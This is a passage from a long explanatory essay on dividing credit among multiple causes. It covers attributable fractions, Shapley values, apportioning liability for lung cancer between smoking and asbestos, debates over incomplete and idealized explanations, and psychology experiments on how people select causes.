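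Lee and Wu objected that such a total is hard to interpret and leaves no room for other causes. But removing different causes can prevent the same cases, so the total doesn't rule out other causes. People can make the same mistake when the total is below 100%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how people have used a figure of about 25% for the main risk factors for breast cancer to imply that 75% of the disease is unexplained. In the two-cause table, someone who knew only about A could conclude that 43% of the outcome was left to explain, even though B's share is 71%.

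Lee and Wu's own method lists the interaction separately. For deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan, it assigns 19.7% to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, 27.1% to their interaction and 34.7% to neither, totaling 100%. Lee and Wu expect that ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6% of the deaths, because it would eliminate both those due to betel alone and those due to the interaction. The method depends on several assumptions that they admit are hard to check, including that neither habit ever protects anyone and that no two sufficient sets of causes are completed at the same moment. They also do not settle how to divide the interaction between the causes.

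Some totals are wrong because the fractions were calculated with different denominators. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk of cancer, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both. It calculates fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, which add up to 54.2%, although the two exposures together account for only about 44%. If the risk of a person with neither exposure is 1, the exposures add 0.2 and 0.6 to the average risk in the population, making it 1.8. The paper's fractions come from dividing 0.2 by 1.2 and 0.6 by 1.6. Dividing both by 1.8 gives 11% and 33%, which add up to 44%.

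Redundancy has the opposite result. In the lawn table, both attributable shares are zero, although removing both causes together would eliminate the whole effect. *Sufficient component cause simulations* explains that when sets of causes are redundant, two quantities that epidemiologists often want to equate differ. The excess fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without an exposure, and the etiologic fraction is the share that the exposure helped to produce. If every case had a backup cause, the excess fraction could be zero even when the etiologic fraction was 100%.

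### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group of players achieves together, and it works for causes as well. We introduce the causes one at a time, record how much each one adds, and average the results over every order. In the two-cause table, A adds 10 if it comes first and 40 if it comes after B, so its average is 25. B adds 20 if it comes first and 50 if it comes after A, so its average is 35. The two shares add up to 60, the whole rise above the baseline of 10.

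For any number of causes n, the share of cause i is

φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The sum runs over every group S that includes i. |S| is the number of causes in the group, and v(S) is the group's effect above the baseline. The factor in front is the proportion of orders in which i completes S. With two causes, two groups include A (A alone, and A with B), and each gets a weight of one half.

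The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing an effect among its causes that satisfies three axioms (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). The first requires the shares to add up to the joint effect and gives nothing to a cause that never changes the outcome. The second, symmetry, requires the shares to depend only on the causes' effects, not on their names. The third, linearity, requires that if an effect is the sum of two others, each cause's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

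The two-cause table shows what each axiom does. Of its 60 units above the baseline, 10 appear whenever A is present, 20 appear whenever B is present, and 30 appear only when both are. The first axiom assigns the 10 to A and the 20 to B. Symmetry assigns 15 of the 30 to each, because A and B have the same role in producing it. Linearity allows these shares to be added, which gives 25 for A and 35 for B.

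The axioms give a single answer that doesn't depend on the order of the causes, and the shares add up to the whole effect. But the axioms simply stipulate that the interaction must be divided, and that it must be divided equally. Suppose that one man mixes mortar for an hour and another spends ten hours laying bricks, and that there would be no wall without both. The rule credits each man with half of the wall. This doesn't measure how much of the wall each man built, though it may be a sensible way to split a payment.

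The results for the three kinds of table are as follows:

| | Lost if A is removed | Lost if B is removed | Shapley share of A | Shapley share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First table (60 above baseline)** | 40 | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| **Either cause is enough (the lawn)** | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **Both causes are needed (the wall)** | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value avoids the odd result that two redundant causes both get no credit. But it assigns the same shares whether either cause would be enough alone or both are needed, and anyone trying to prevent the effect would have to distinguish these cases. It also doesn't account for pre-emption. If one rock breaks a window and a second then flies through the empty frame, the second rock still gets half the credit for the break.

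Epidemiologists have used the same averaging since 1995. Ferguson and colleagues applied it to INTERSTROKE, a study of stroke patients and comparable people without stroke in 32 countries. Ten risk factors can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so the team averaged over a random sample of orders. They also had to allow for risk factors affecting one another. For example, a better diet can lower blood pressure, which leaves less for a later blood-pressure programme to prevent. If a health authority plans to improve diets first, the figures for that order are more useful than the average, because a real programme follows only one order.

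### Degrees of causal contribution

Attributable fractions and Shapley shares both come from comparing outcomes. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, tried to measure contribution more directly. Several lawyers and philosophers had denied that causation comes in degrees, on the grounds that something either is a cause or is not. Kaiserman agreed, but argued that events can still contribute to a causing in different degrees. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, they surround it together, and neither surrounds it "a lot", but Alice contributes more to the surrounding if she has longer arms than Bob.

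In Kaiserman's main example, a company's committee votes unanimously to keep some old equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes and the other three members have one each, so three of the five votes are enough. No single member made a difference, because the motion would still have passed if any one of them had opposed it. Yet the chair seems to have contributed more than the others.

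Kaiserman starts from sets of causes that are sufficient for the effect and contain nothing unnecessary. Here there are four such sets: the chair with each of the other three members, and those three members together. Within a set, each cause's degree of contribution is the probability of the effect given that cause, divided by the sum of these probabilities for all the causes in the set. Suppose each member had a 50% chance of voting for the motion. The probability of it passing would be 0.875 given the chair's support and 0.625 given an ordinary member's. In a set of the chair and one other member, the chair's contribution is 0.875/1.5, or about 58%, and the other member's is about 42%. In the set of three ordinary members, each contributes a third.

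So an ordinary member has no single share in the injury. The member contributed 42% to one causing of it and 33% to another, and the injury had four causings in all. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, whose measure Kaiserman discusses, do assign single shares by counting how many of the sufficient sets each cause belongs to. This gives the chair 3/9 and the others 2/9 each. The Shapley value would give the chair 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. All of these measures rank the chair first, but we can't tell from the votes alone which numbers are right.

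When an effect has only one sufficient set, counting sets gives every cause in it an equal share, whereas Kaiserman's measure can give them different ones. But its probabilities raise the problem of locality again. If a fire needs both a spark and dry grass, and the two are independent, the probability of a fire given a spark is the probability of dry grass. If the grass is dry nine days in ten and there is a spark one day in ten, the spark contributes 90% and the grass 10%. If the grass were dry only one day in ten, they would contribute 50% each, although nothing about the fire itself would have changed. Kaiserman accepts that degrees of contribution depend on which facts we hold fixed, so this isn't a contradiction in the theory. But it means that the measure, unlike a count of bricks, depends on more than what happened in the particular case.

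### Responsibility and compensation

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that even if causal contributions could be divided, responsibility could not be divided in the same way. Philosophers now use the term "pie fallacy" for the belief that every outcome carries a fixed amount of responsibility, so that each person's share shrinks as more people become involved. (This pie is unrelated to Rothman's causal pies.) It would be strange if a gunman who killed someone with one shot became half as responsible because a second gunman fired an equally deadly shot at the same moment.

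The case is harder when it takes both gunmen's bullets to kill the victim. Zimmerman held that the first gunman is still as responsible as a lone killer would be. Every shot kills only if other conditions hold, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest, and he saw no reason why it should matter that one of those conditions is another person's shot. Kaiserman's account of causation supports a different answer. On this account, the death has two complete causings, one by each gunman, when either bullet is enough, but only one causing, to which each gunman merely contributed, when both are needed. Kaiserman thinks responsibility should follow the degree of contribution. A reply to Zimmerman on these lines would have to treat the second shot as a cause and the missing vest as only a background condition, so it would be no stronger than that distinction.

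Compensation is different, because the payments should add up to the victim's loss. A court that holds several parties liable may need shares that total 100% even if responsibility has no natural total. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate them. Its main example is a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In its data, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. By the removal method, smoking's share of the joint risk would be 85% and asbestos's would be 79%.

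Luo and colleagues assume that the two exposures don't affect each other, that no other difference between the groups distorts the four risks (no confounding), and that neither exposure ever prevents the cancer. A worker who had both exposures and became ill must then belong to one of five types, depending on whether the cancer needed both exposures, either one, smoking in particular, asbestos in particular, or neither. The basic rule gives full responsibility to an exposure that was the only active cause, half to each if both were active, and none to either if the cancer would have occurred anyway. Averaging over the types gives 51.77% for smoking, 45.57% for asbestos and 2.66% for background causes. These are the Shapley shares divided by the joint risk.

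We can't tell from the four risks how many workers belong to each type, but the total shares under this rule don't depend on it. If we replace one worker whose cancer depended only on smoking and one whose cancer depended only on asbestos with one who needed both exposures and one for whom either was enough, all four risks stay the same. The total shares also stay the same, because the rule assigns one unit of responsibility to smoking and one to asbestos in each pair.

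The choice of rule matters much more. Luo and colleagues tried a rule that assigns more to the patient's own vulnerability, which reduced the shares to 32.55% for smoking and 30.07% for asbestos. A rule that treats the employer's negligence as more blameworthy gave asbestos between 56% and 57%, and one weighted against smoking gave smoking between 61% and 62%. The last two results are ranges because the unknown mix of types affects the shares under those rules. Either exposure can therefore get the larger share from the same data, depending on the rule, and Luo and colleagues leave that choice to experts in law and other fields. Courts don't always divide liability. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), which Luo and colleagues discuss, exposure at work had raised the risk of an asbestos-related cancer to only about 1.18 times its background level, but the UK Supreme Court still assigned full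 responsibility to that exposure.

Sometimes the rule makes less difference. Luo and colleagues repeated the calculation with an invented risk of 4% for asbestos alone and left the other three risks unchanged. Asbestos then had a larger share than smoking under all four rules, even the one weighted against smoking, although its share still ranged from about 45% to 88%.

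## When an explanation may leave out true causes

A court that divides liability for lung cancer in a worker who smoked and was exposed to asbestos has to consider both causes. In most explanations, people name one or two causes and leave out the rest. They could hardly list them all, because the causes of any event stretch back indefinitely. Philosophers disagree about whether leaving out a cause is always a compromise or can sometimes make an explanation better.

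### Explanations that are true but incomplete

In 1981, doctors in Los Angeles and New York noticed clusters of rare illnesses, mostly in young men, and the search for a cause eventually led to the retroviruses that cause AIDS. Humphreys, in *Scientific Explanation*, used this case to show that an explanation can be true without being complete. Humphreys thought that an explanation should cite "the causes, nothing but the causes, yet not all the causes". The AIDS researchers never claimed that nothing else raised or lowered a patient's risk, so later discoveries could add to their explanation without undermining it.

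Under the middle part of that rule, an explanation is false if it cites anything that was not a cause. Suppose someone casts a spell on some salt and then stirs it into warm water. The salt did have a spell on it, and it did dissolve, but an explanation that cites the spell is false because the spell did not cause the salt to dissolve. On Humphreys's account, an explanation can still be true if it leaves out a cause.

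Humphreys also separated causes that promote an effect from causes that work against it. Bubonic plague kills 50 to 90 per cent of untreated patients, but only 5 to 10 per cent of those who take an antibiotic such as tetracycline. If Albert caught the plague, took tetracycline and died, he died because of the plague, despite the tetracycline. It would be absurd to say that he died because of both. The general form is "Y because of Φ, despite Ψ", where Y is the effect, Φ lists one or more contributing causes, Ψ lists any counteracting ones, and either list can be incomplete.

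This form contains no probabilities, partly because Humphreys wanted incomplete explanations to be able to be true. If an explanation of a smoker's lung cancer had to state his true chance of getting it, it would have to account for everything that affected his risk, including the minute effect of cosmic radiation from Alpha Centauri. An explanation that ignored the radiation would give the wrong number and so be false. "Smoking raised his chance" can be true without mentioning the radiation, provided that smoking raises the chance whatever else is present.

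Humphreys required every cause to keep its direction in this way, so that people can combine two partial explanations into a better one. He thought many supposedly rival explanations of why the Confederate States lost the American Civil War might all be true, and that historians were arguing about which factor had the most influence. But not every cause meets this requirement. Factor E in Gatto and Campbell's causal pies can produce a disease in one person and prevent it in another, so nobody can tell whether to list it after "because of" or "despite" without knowing which other factors it acts with.

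In 1981 the philosopher Peter Railton imagined an "ideal explanatory text" for each event, which would set out all its causes, the laws connecting them and the mechanisms behind those laws. He didn't expect scientists to write such texts, but he thought they should aim to be able to fill in any part on request. An incomplete explanation gives some information about this text, and it explains more if it gives more.

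On this view, an omission is a gap even when it is excusable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a dispute over one such gap. Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse gave a role to channels in the cell membrane but didn't specify the molecular mechanisms that open and close them. The philosopher Carl Craver called the model a "mechanism sketch" rather than a fully satisfactory explanation. Other philosophers replied that omitting detail can improve an explanation, or at least not harm it. Craver has denied holding that more detail is always better, and he accepts that scientists have legitimate practical reasons for leaving things out. The two sides still disagree about whether there are ever more than practical reasons for doing so.

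### Three kinds of idealization

An idealization is a deliberate falsehood or omission made for a purpose. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) sorts idealizations by their purposes, which also determine whether the missing detail should eventually be added back.

Scientists use Galilean idealization when the full problem is too hard to solve. In Humphreys's example, the simplest model of the earth's rotation treats the sun as fixed, which makes the earth's angular momentum constant. Physicists can then add smaller influences, such as the friction of the tides, which slows the rotation. Scientists should restore the omitted detail as their mathematics and computers improve.

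Minimalist idealization keeps only the core causes of an effect. For example, the derivation of Boyle's law described below leaves out collisions between gas molecules. This omission is meant to be permanent, because adding the collisions back would not explain the law any better.

Scientists use the third kind, multiple-models idealization, when no single model can meet their aims. Weather forecasters, for instance, run several models of the atmosphere that rest on different and partly incompatible assumptions. One model may include detail that another lacks, but nobody expects to merge them into one complete model. Walmsley (2018), in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, objected that this category misdescribes ensemble modelling, in which scientists use a collection of models together.

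In *Idealization*, Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) held that each kind of idealization has its own justification. The justification for the Galilean kind depends on a plan to restore the omitted detail later, which may be hard to do. *Deidealization*, a study of economics, describes restoring detail to models as "both habitual and challenging". Luo and Chua (2026) argue that philosophers have set too high a standard for restoring detail. Under their more relaxed standard, scientists can check an idealization by changing assumptions within a model, comparing the model with others, or taking measurements.

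### Strevens's test

Strevens (2011) argued in *Depth* that an explanation should contain only what makes a difference to whether the effect occurs. This gives us more than a practical reason to leave out other causes. His test starts with true statements about causes, from which it follows that the effect occurred. The derivation must run from causes to effect, as the causal process does. We then remove one statement. If the effect still follows, that factor made no difference and we leave it out. If the effect no longer follows, we put the statement back and try a less specific version of it. The explanation is what remains when we can't remove or weaken anything else.

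Suppose a vandal throws a red rock with 25 joules of energy, a headwind takes away 1 joule, and any blow of more than 10 joules will break the window. We can leave the rock's colour out of an explanation of why the window broke. We can also leave out the exact strength of the wind, because any wind that took less than 15 joules would have left the rock with enough energy to break the window. We can say that the rock hit the glass with more than 10 joules, rather than exactly 24. The wind acted on the rock and may have affected the shape of the pieces, but it made no difference to whether the window broke.

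We can weaken a statement only so far before it explains poorly. "Either a rock or a sonic boom hit the window" still implies that the window broke, but it is a poor explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens rules out such statements by requiring that all the processes a statement covers be close to one another in terms of fundamental physics.

When two rocks hit the window together, under the test we can remove either rock from the explanation, but not both, so there are two minimal explanations, each with one rock. Potochnik notes in *Explanation and Understanding* that Strevens counts a factor as a difference-maker if it appears in any such explanation, and that he regards each of these explanations as complete. So each rock counts as a difference-maker even though the window would have broken without it, and an explanation that names only one rock can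 be complete.

Strevens's best-known case is Boyle's law, which states that the pressure of a fixed amount of gas multiplied by its volume is constant if the temperature doesn't change. The usual derivation treats the molecules as points that never collide with one another. Imagine N molecules of mass m in a cube with sides of length L. A molecule moving towards one wall at speed v bounces off, crosses the cube and comes back, a distance of 2L, so it hits that wall v/2L times a second. Each hit reverses its motion and gives the wall a momentum of 2mv. The average force is the product of the two, mv²/L. Adding up the forces from all the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall, L², gives the pressure P:

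P = Nm⟨v²⟩/L³, and therefore PV = Nm⟨v²⟩

Here V is the volume, L³, and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² over the molecules. This average depends only on the temperature, so PV is constant.

Real molecules collide all the time. But a collision only passes momentum from one molecule to another, and Strevens argues that collisions make no difference to whether a gas obeys the law. The derivation could leave them out. Strevens suggests that physicists instead say there are none, partly to keep things simple and partly to communicate that collisions don't matter here, contrary to what people might expect. This works only for readers who know that molecules do collide, because a student who didn't know would learn something false.

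Whether an omitted factor makes a difference also depends on the case. The van der Waals equation allows for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, which the derivation leaves out. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 24-litre container, it gives a pressure within half a per cent of the simple theory's. In a half-litre container, it gives about 40 bar, while the simple theory gives 50. An explanation of the pressure in the small container would have to include at least one factor that we could leave out for the large one.

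### Leaving out causes that made a difference

Potochnik goes further than Strevens in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, arguing that a good explanation may leave out even a cause that made a significant difference, because the purpose of an explanation is to show a causal pattern. A causal pattern is a dependence of one thing on another and the range of circumstances in which it holds, and it can have exceptions. One event usually fits several patterns, and the right one to show depends on what the people asking are investigating.

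One of her examples is the Harris sparrow, whose flocks contain both dark and pale birds. Dark birds are aggressive and drive pale ones away from food. The biologist John Maynard Smith explained the mixture with the Hawk-Dove game, a model in which two dark birds fight when they meet, and each has an even chance of getting the food or getting hurt. A dark bird takes food from a pale one without a fight, and two pale birds share. Suppose the food is worth 2 units and an injury takes away 8. If a quarter of the flock is dark, a dark bird gains an average of ¼ × (2 − 8)/2 + ¾ × 2 = 0.75 per meeting, and a pale bird gains ¾ × 1 = 0.75. If more than a quarter were dark, pale birds would gain more than dark ones, and if fewer were, dark birds would gain more, so the mixture lasts.

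This model assumes that birds inherit their colour but leaves out how. If the same genes can produce either colour, another biologist might explain the mixture by how the environment affects feather development. Those processes also affect the birds' colour, but Potochnik thinks Maynard Smith's explanation is better without them, because it shows what the sparrows have in common with other species in the same kind of contest.

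*Idealization and Many Aims* applies the same reasoning to models that assume an infinite population. This assumption removes genetic drift, random change in how common a trait is. A biologist studying natural selection may use it even if drift affected the outcome, as long as drift didn't overwhelm the effect of selection, but a biologist studying drift can't. If the aim is to describe every important influence, whether the assumption is acceptable depends on how much drift there was.

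The two views give different answers when an effect has two large causes. Suppose the first two-cause table gives the height of a plant in centimetres, with extra water as A and fertiliser as B. The plant had both and grew to 70 cm. If we ask why it grew taller than 60 cm, Strevens must keep both causes, because it would have reached only 30 cm without the extra water and 20 cm without the fertiliser. If we asked why it passed 25 cm, he would leave out the water, since the fertiliser alone would have been enough, although the plant would have been 40 cm shorter without the water. If we asked why it passed 15 cm, either cause alone would explain it.

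Potochnik could explain why the plant passed 60 cm by the water alone, if the question came from someone studying irrigation. But she doesn't let the fertiliser disappear completely. An adequate explanation has to satisfy this condition:

Pr(E | C) ≈ Pr(E | C and K), for every K

Given the causal information in the explanation (C), learning about any other events in the effect's history (K) should not much change the probability of the effect (E). Suppose half of the plants that got extra water also got fertiliser. A plant with extra water then has a 50 per cent chance of passing 60 cm, but this rises to 100 per cent if we add that the plant had fertiliser. "Because of the extra water" therefore fails the test. It passes if the explanation assumes the fertiliser, or if the speaker and the listener both know about it. Potochnik gives the example of a kitchen light that comes on only after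 she has reset a tripped circuit breaker. "Because I flipped the switch" is an adequate explanation only for someone who knows about the breaker.

The two views are closer than they first appear, because Strevens also lets us put a cause into a background "framework". We can explain a man's survival by an antidote, given that he drank poison, and the plant's height by the water, given the fertiliser. But Strevens considers explanations that rely on a framework inferior to those that don't, while Potochnik considers them just as good and often better.

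Potochnik's main evidence is what scientists do. Ecologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations to explain how numbers of predators and prey rise and fall, without saying how the predators catch their prey. By Strevens's standard, an account with those details would be better, but ecologists only occasionally look for one. She also objects to how Strevens treats small causes. He suggested leaving the pull of the other planets out of an explanation of Mars's orbit to make it more general, and said that such causes then contribute nothing to our understanding. But someone who asks why Mars has its exact orbit, given the pull of the sun, wants to know about the other planets.

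Potochnik seems right about scientific practice, and this counts against Strevens's ranking because he says that practice is his most important source of evidence. It is also hard to tell how his test would settle particular cases. The test balances generality and accuracy against the requirement that the processes covered be similar, and the review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he gives no way to measure any of the three. The drawback of Potochnik's view is that an explanation can be adequate for the people it was written for and inadequate for other readers. An explanation that names both the water and the fertiliser would serve both groups.

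Some cases may also not fit either of them neatly. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that we can't separate many of the best scientific models into parts that describe the relevant causes and parts that distort only irrelevant ones. For instance, if a biologist's equations for natural selection hold only in an infinite population, the assumption of infinite size removes drift but also shapes what the model implies about selection.

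### Whether abstract explanations are better

Strevens and Potochnik both think that making an explanation more abstract can improve it, and many philosophers agree. Clarke argued in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail* that this consensus is an illusion, because these philosophers mean at least four different things by "abstract".

Suppose Eve takes 2,500 milligrams of the drug mescaline and hallucinates, and any dose above 1,000 milligrams would have made her hallucinate. An explanation of this might be abstract in different ways. It might use a generalization about all mammals rather than only humans, or one that covers every possible dose rather than just a few. It might state a less specific fact about Eve, such as that she took "more than 1,000 milligrams". Or it might be easier to follow. An explanation can be abstract in one of these ways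 without the others, so an argument for one kind of abstraction doesn't automatically support the rest.

A generalization about all mammals can help to explain why a monkey called Mojo hallucinated, but it isn't obvious that the generalization tells us anything more about Eve. Arguing that it does requires a further principle, such as that explaining something means unifying it with other cases. Clarke had a more direct argument for citing the less specific fact. "More than 1,000 milligrams" suggests that 1,200 would also have made Eve hallucinate and that 800 would not, while "2,500 milligrams" suggests neither.

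Being easy to follow makes an explanation better only for readers with limited reasoning ability. For example, if a flame supplies heat Q to a gas and the gas does work W on a piston, the energy of the gas rises when Q > W, or equivalently when (√Q + √W)(√Q − √W) > 0. Most people would learn more from the first condition, but a perfect mathematician would learn the same from both.

Clarke defended some versions of the view that abstractness is a virtue, but his distinctions show that it isn't enough to call an explanation better because it is more abstract. In one of his examples, an epidemiologist traces every infection to explain why over a million people had herpes in 1990. Another cites the number of carriers the year before and the structure of the society's sexual relationships. The second explanation is more abstract in only two of the four senses, since the facts it states are less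 specific and it is easier to follow. Clarke also noted that the idea of difference-making on which Strevens relies is highly controversial.

### When an omission misleads

Clarke pointed out that a short explanation conveys more than it states. "Eve hallucinated because she took over 1,000 milligrams of mescaline and is a lawyer" might state two facts about Eve, but it also suggests that her profession mattered. Leaving something out can also create a false impression. Someone told only that the plant grew tall because of the extra water may infer that the water was the only cause.

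Listeners are likely to take the named cause as the only one when they don't know about the others and have no reason to expect any. Potochnik imagines a girl, Laura, with a variant of the BDNF gene that affects how people respond to stress and can lead them to start smoking. "Laura started smoking because of her BDNF variant" names a real cause, but it could easily suggest that her surroundings had nothing to do with it. The geneticists whose research inspired the example avoided this by describing the other influences on smoking before turning to genes. A phrase such as "among other causes" is often enough.

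Adding "among other causes" to an explanation isn't enough if the listener is going to act on it. A gardener who hears that the plant grew to 70 cm because of extra water, among other causes, won't think that water was the only cause. But if the gardener gives another plant extra water and no fertiliser, it will grow to only 20 cm. A factory owner who hears that smoking, among other causes, explains the workers' lung cancers has no particular reason to remove the asbestos, although removing it would greatly reduce the risk to workers who smoke.

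## Why people name one cause

People often name a single cause even when they know about others. They say that striking a match caused the flame, and rarely mention the oxygen in the air, although the match would not have lit without it. Philosophers use the term "causal selection" for picking out one of several causes as "the" cause and treating the rest as background conditions. Philosophers disagree about whether the choice has any objective basis.

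Mill thought people follow no principle when they name one cause. In *Of the Law of Universal Causation*, a chapter of *A System of Logic*, he held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and he criticised the "capricious manner" in which people choose one. When a stone sinks in water, someone could name the earth's attraction or the stone's being denser than water, and either answer would pass in conversation. Mill noticed that people tend to name the event that came last. They say that a man died because he ate a certain dish, not because of the constitution that made it deadly to him, since he could have lived with that constitution for years. But they don't always do this. They also say that an army was surprised because the sentinel was off his post, although his absence neither brought the enemy nor put the soldiers to sleep. Lewis was just as dismissive in 1973, saying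 he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination" (quoted in Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?*).

### Abnormality and comparison

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré disagreed with Mill in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They thought people name either something abnormal or a deliberate human act as the cause. Oxygen is normally present, so it is only a condition of most fires. But if a factory takes precautions to keep oxygen out of a manufacturing process, and a fire starts because some got in, it is natural to call the oxygen the cause. Lipton notes in *Causation Outside the Law* that they thought the distinction between causes and "mere conditions" was often a matter of fact, not legal policy. Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that psychological experiments support both principles.

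In 1988 the philosopher Germund Hesslow proposed a more general account. He argued that to explain why one thing has a property, we compare it with something that lacks the property and name a condition that only the first one has. Oxygen can't explain why this match lit and the one still in the box did not, because both were surrounded by it. Abnormal causes stand out because people usually compare an event with the normal case.

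The plant in the earlier example grew to 70 cm with extra water and fertiliser. If the plant beside it got only fertiliser and grew to 30 cm, the extra water explains the difference. If the neighbouring plant got only extra water and grew to 20 cm, the fertiliser explains the difference. If the neighbouring plant got neither and grew to 10 cm, we need both to explain the difference. The explanation changes because we are comparing the first plant with a different neighbour each time, even though its own history and the way water and fertiliser affect growth stay the same.

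In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen made such comparisons part of the question. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why Adam, rather than Eve, ate it, why he ate an apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?"

Van Fraassen applied the idea to paresis. Only people with untreated syphilis can get this disease, and most of them never do. Suppose a town's mayor has it. His untreated syphilis caused it, and that is a good answer if we ask why he got paresis rather than some healthy neighbour, but it is useless if we ask why he got it rather than the other members of his country club, who all have untreated syphilis too.

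Philosophers disagree about what a good contrastive answer must contain. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, required information about the event's causes that would not have applied to the alternative. In his example, he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford because Monash University in Melbourne invited him. His liking for good philosophy would not explain the choice, since it would also have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. Lipton objected, in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), that this condition is too weak. If Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would still meet the condition but would not explain why he chose Melbourne. Lipton instead required a cause of the actual event with nothing corresponding to it in the case of the alternative.

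On these accounts, people who name different causes may not disagree, because they may be answering different questions. This undermines Mill's argument that the choice of cause is capricious. He showed that people can name almost any condition as the cause, but not that they can do so when answering the same question.

### How abnormality affects judgements

Psychologists have tested which cause people choose when nobody states a contrast. In one well-known story, a professor and an administrative assistant both take pens from a receptionist's desk, and she later has none left to write down an important message. *Causal selection and causal decision theory* (McHugh, 2024) describes two versions, one in which only administrators may take the pens and one in which professors may too. In experiments with the first version, people rate the professor's act as more of a cause than the assistant's,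 although the receptionist would have had a pen if either had left theirs.

The preference reverses when each cause is enough by itself. People then tend to choose the more normal one. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), whose work Woodward reviews, proposed a single formula for both patterns:

strength of C = Pr(C absent) × necessity + Pr(C present) × sufficiency

Necessity is the probability that the effect would not have happened without C. Sufficiency is the probability that adding C would have produced the effect in a case where C was absent.

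Suppose a forest fire needs both dry leaves, which are there nine days in ten, and a lit match, which is there one day in ten. Both have a necessity of 1. The match has a sufficiency of 0.9, because the leaves are usually dry, so its strength is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The leaves have a sufficiency of only 0.1, because a match is rarely lit, so their strength is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Now suppose that a sprinkler runs nine nights in ten, that it rains one night in ten, and that tonight both happen. Either is enough to wet the lawn, so both have a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. The sprinkler's strength is 0.9 and the rain's is 0.1, so here the more common cause has the higher strength.

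Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) found the same two patterns with animations of colliding balls, so these patterns do not depend on blaming anyone. But the formula failed in one case, where two balls both had to hit a third to send it through a gate, and barriers blocked both of them. The formula predicted that participants would favour the more commonly blocked ball as the explanation, but they chose each ball about half the time.

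Quillien and Lucas (2023) proposed instead that people imagine many ways things could have gone, most of them close to what did happen, and judge a cause by how strongly it correlates with the effect across those possibilities. They tested this with a game in which a player draws one ball from each of three urns, with chances of 5, 50 and 95 per cent of getting a coloured ball, and wins with at least two coloured balls. When a player drew three coloured balls, people gave the highest rating to the draw from the 50 per cent urn, which was neither the most unusual nor the most normal. Based on the odds alone, ignoring what the player actually drew, that draw has a correlation with winning of about 0.91, against 0.22 for each of the others.

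### Whether "A and B" is one explanation or a list

In all of these experiments, participants judged one cause at a time. In *Plural causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas used the urn game to study how people judge an explanation that names two causes, "A and B". People might judge A and B separately and then add or average the results, or they might judge the pair as a single cause that is present only when both A and B are.

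In the first experiment, 356 participants saw a player named John draw three coloured balls and win. For each urn and each pair of urns, they rated statements such as "John won because he drew a colored ball from box A" from 1 to 9. Their ratings for the 5 per cent urn and the 95 per cent urn did not differ significantly, but they rated the middle and 95 per cent urns together clearly higher than the middle and 5 per cent urns together. If they had judged pairs as lists, it should not have mattered which of these two urns joined the middle one.

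The odds of the game explain why. A player wins half of all rounds. In 95 per cent of those wins, the player draws coloured balls from both the middle urn and the 95 per cent urn, and in only 5 per cent from both the middle urn and the 5 per cent urn. Konuk and colleagues extended the two models above to pairs, and both correctly predicted which pair would come first. The models' predictions for pairs correlated with the average ratings at 0.83 and 0.80, while the average of the single ratings correlated at −0.65. These correlations are based on only three pairs, so they are weaker evidence than the difference between the ratings themselves.

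The second experiment used four urns and had 311 participants. A player could win by drawing coloured balls of one colour from A and B, or of another colour from C and D. The chances of drawing a coloured ball from A, B, C and D were 70, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. When John drew all four, participants rated B and C as the most important single draws, so on the list view "B and C" should have been the best pair. Instead, pairs that completed a winning set had an average rating of 7.02, and pairs that mixed the two sets averaged 4.90.

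Participants did not simply prefer longer explanations, either. In one round, John drew coloured balls from A, B and D but not C, and the one from D did not help him win. Of the 311 participants, 260 gave "A and B" the highest possible rating, and they rated "A, B and D" lower.

These results are good evidence against the list view, but the two models only partly explain them. Neither predicted how strongly people disliked the mixed pairs. Participants may have thought of each winning set as a unit, or just preferred to group balls of the same colour. The models also failed badly when John drew four white balls and lost, with correlations of −0.38 and −0.42. The correlations rose to 0.82 and 0.87 when Konuk and colleagues assumed that people often judged causes as if losing required a white ball from every urn. They compared this to the way "John and Mary don't speak German" means that neither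 does. Because they fitted the strength of this tendency to the same data, their explanation still needs an independent test.

Naming more causes doesn't always make an explanation less misleading. Someone who hears that John won because of B and C may reasonably think that those two draws worked together, when each helped complete a different set.

### One disease or two

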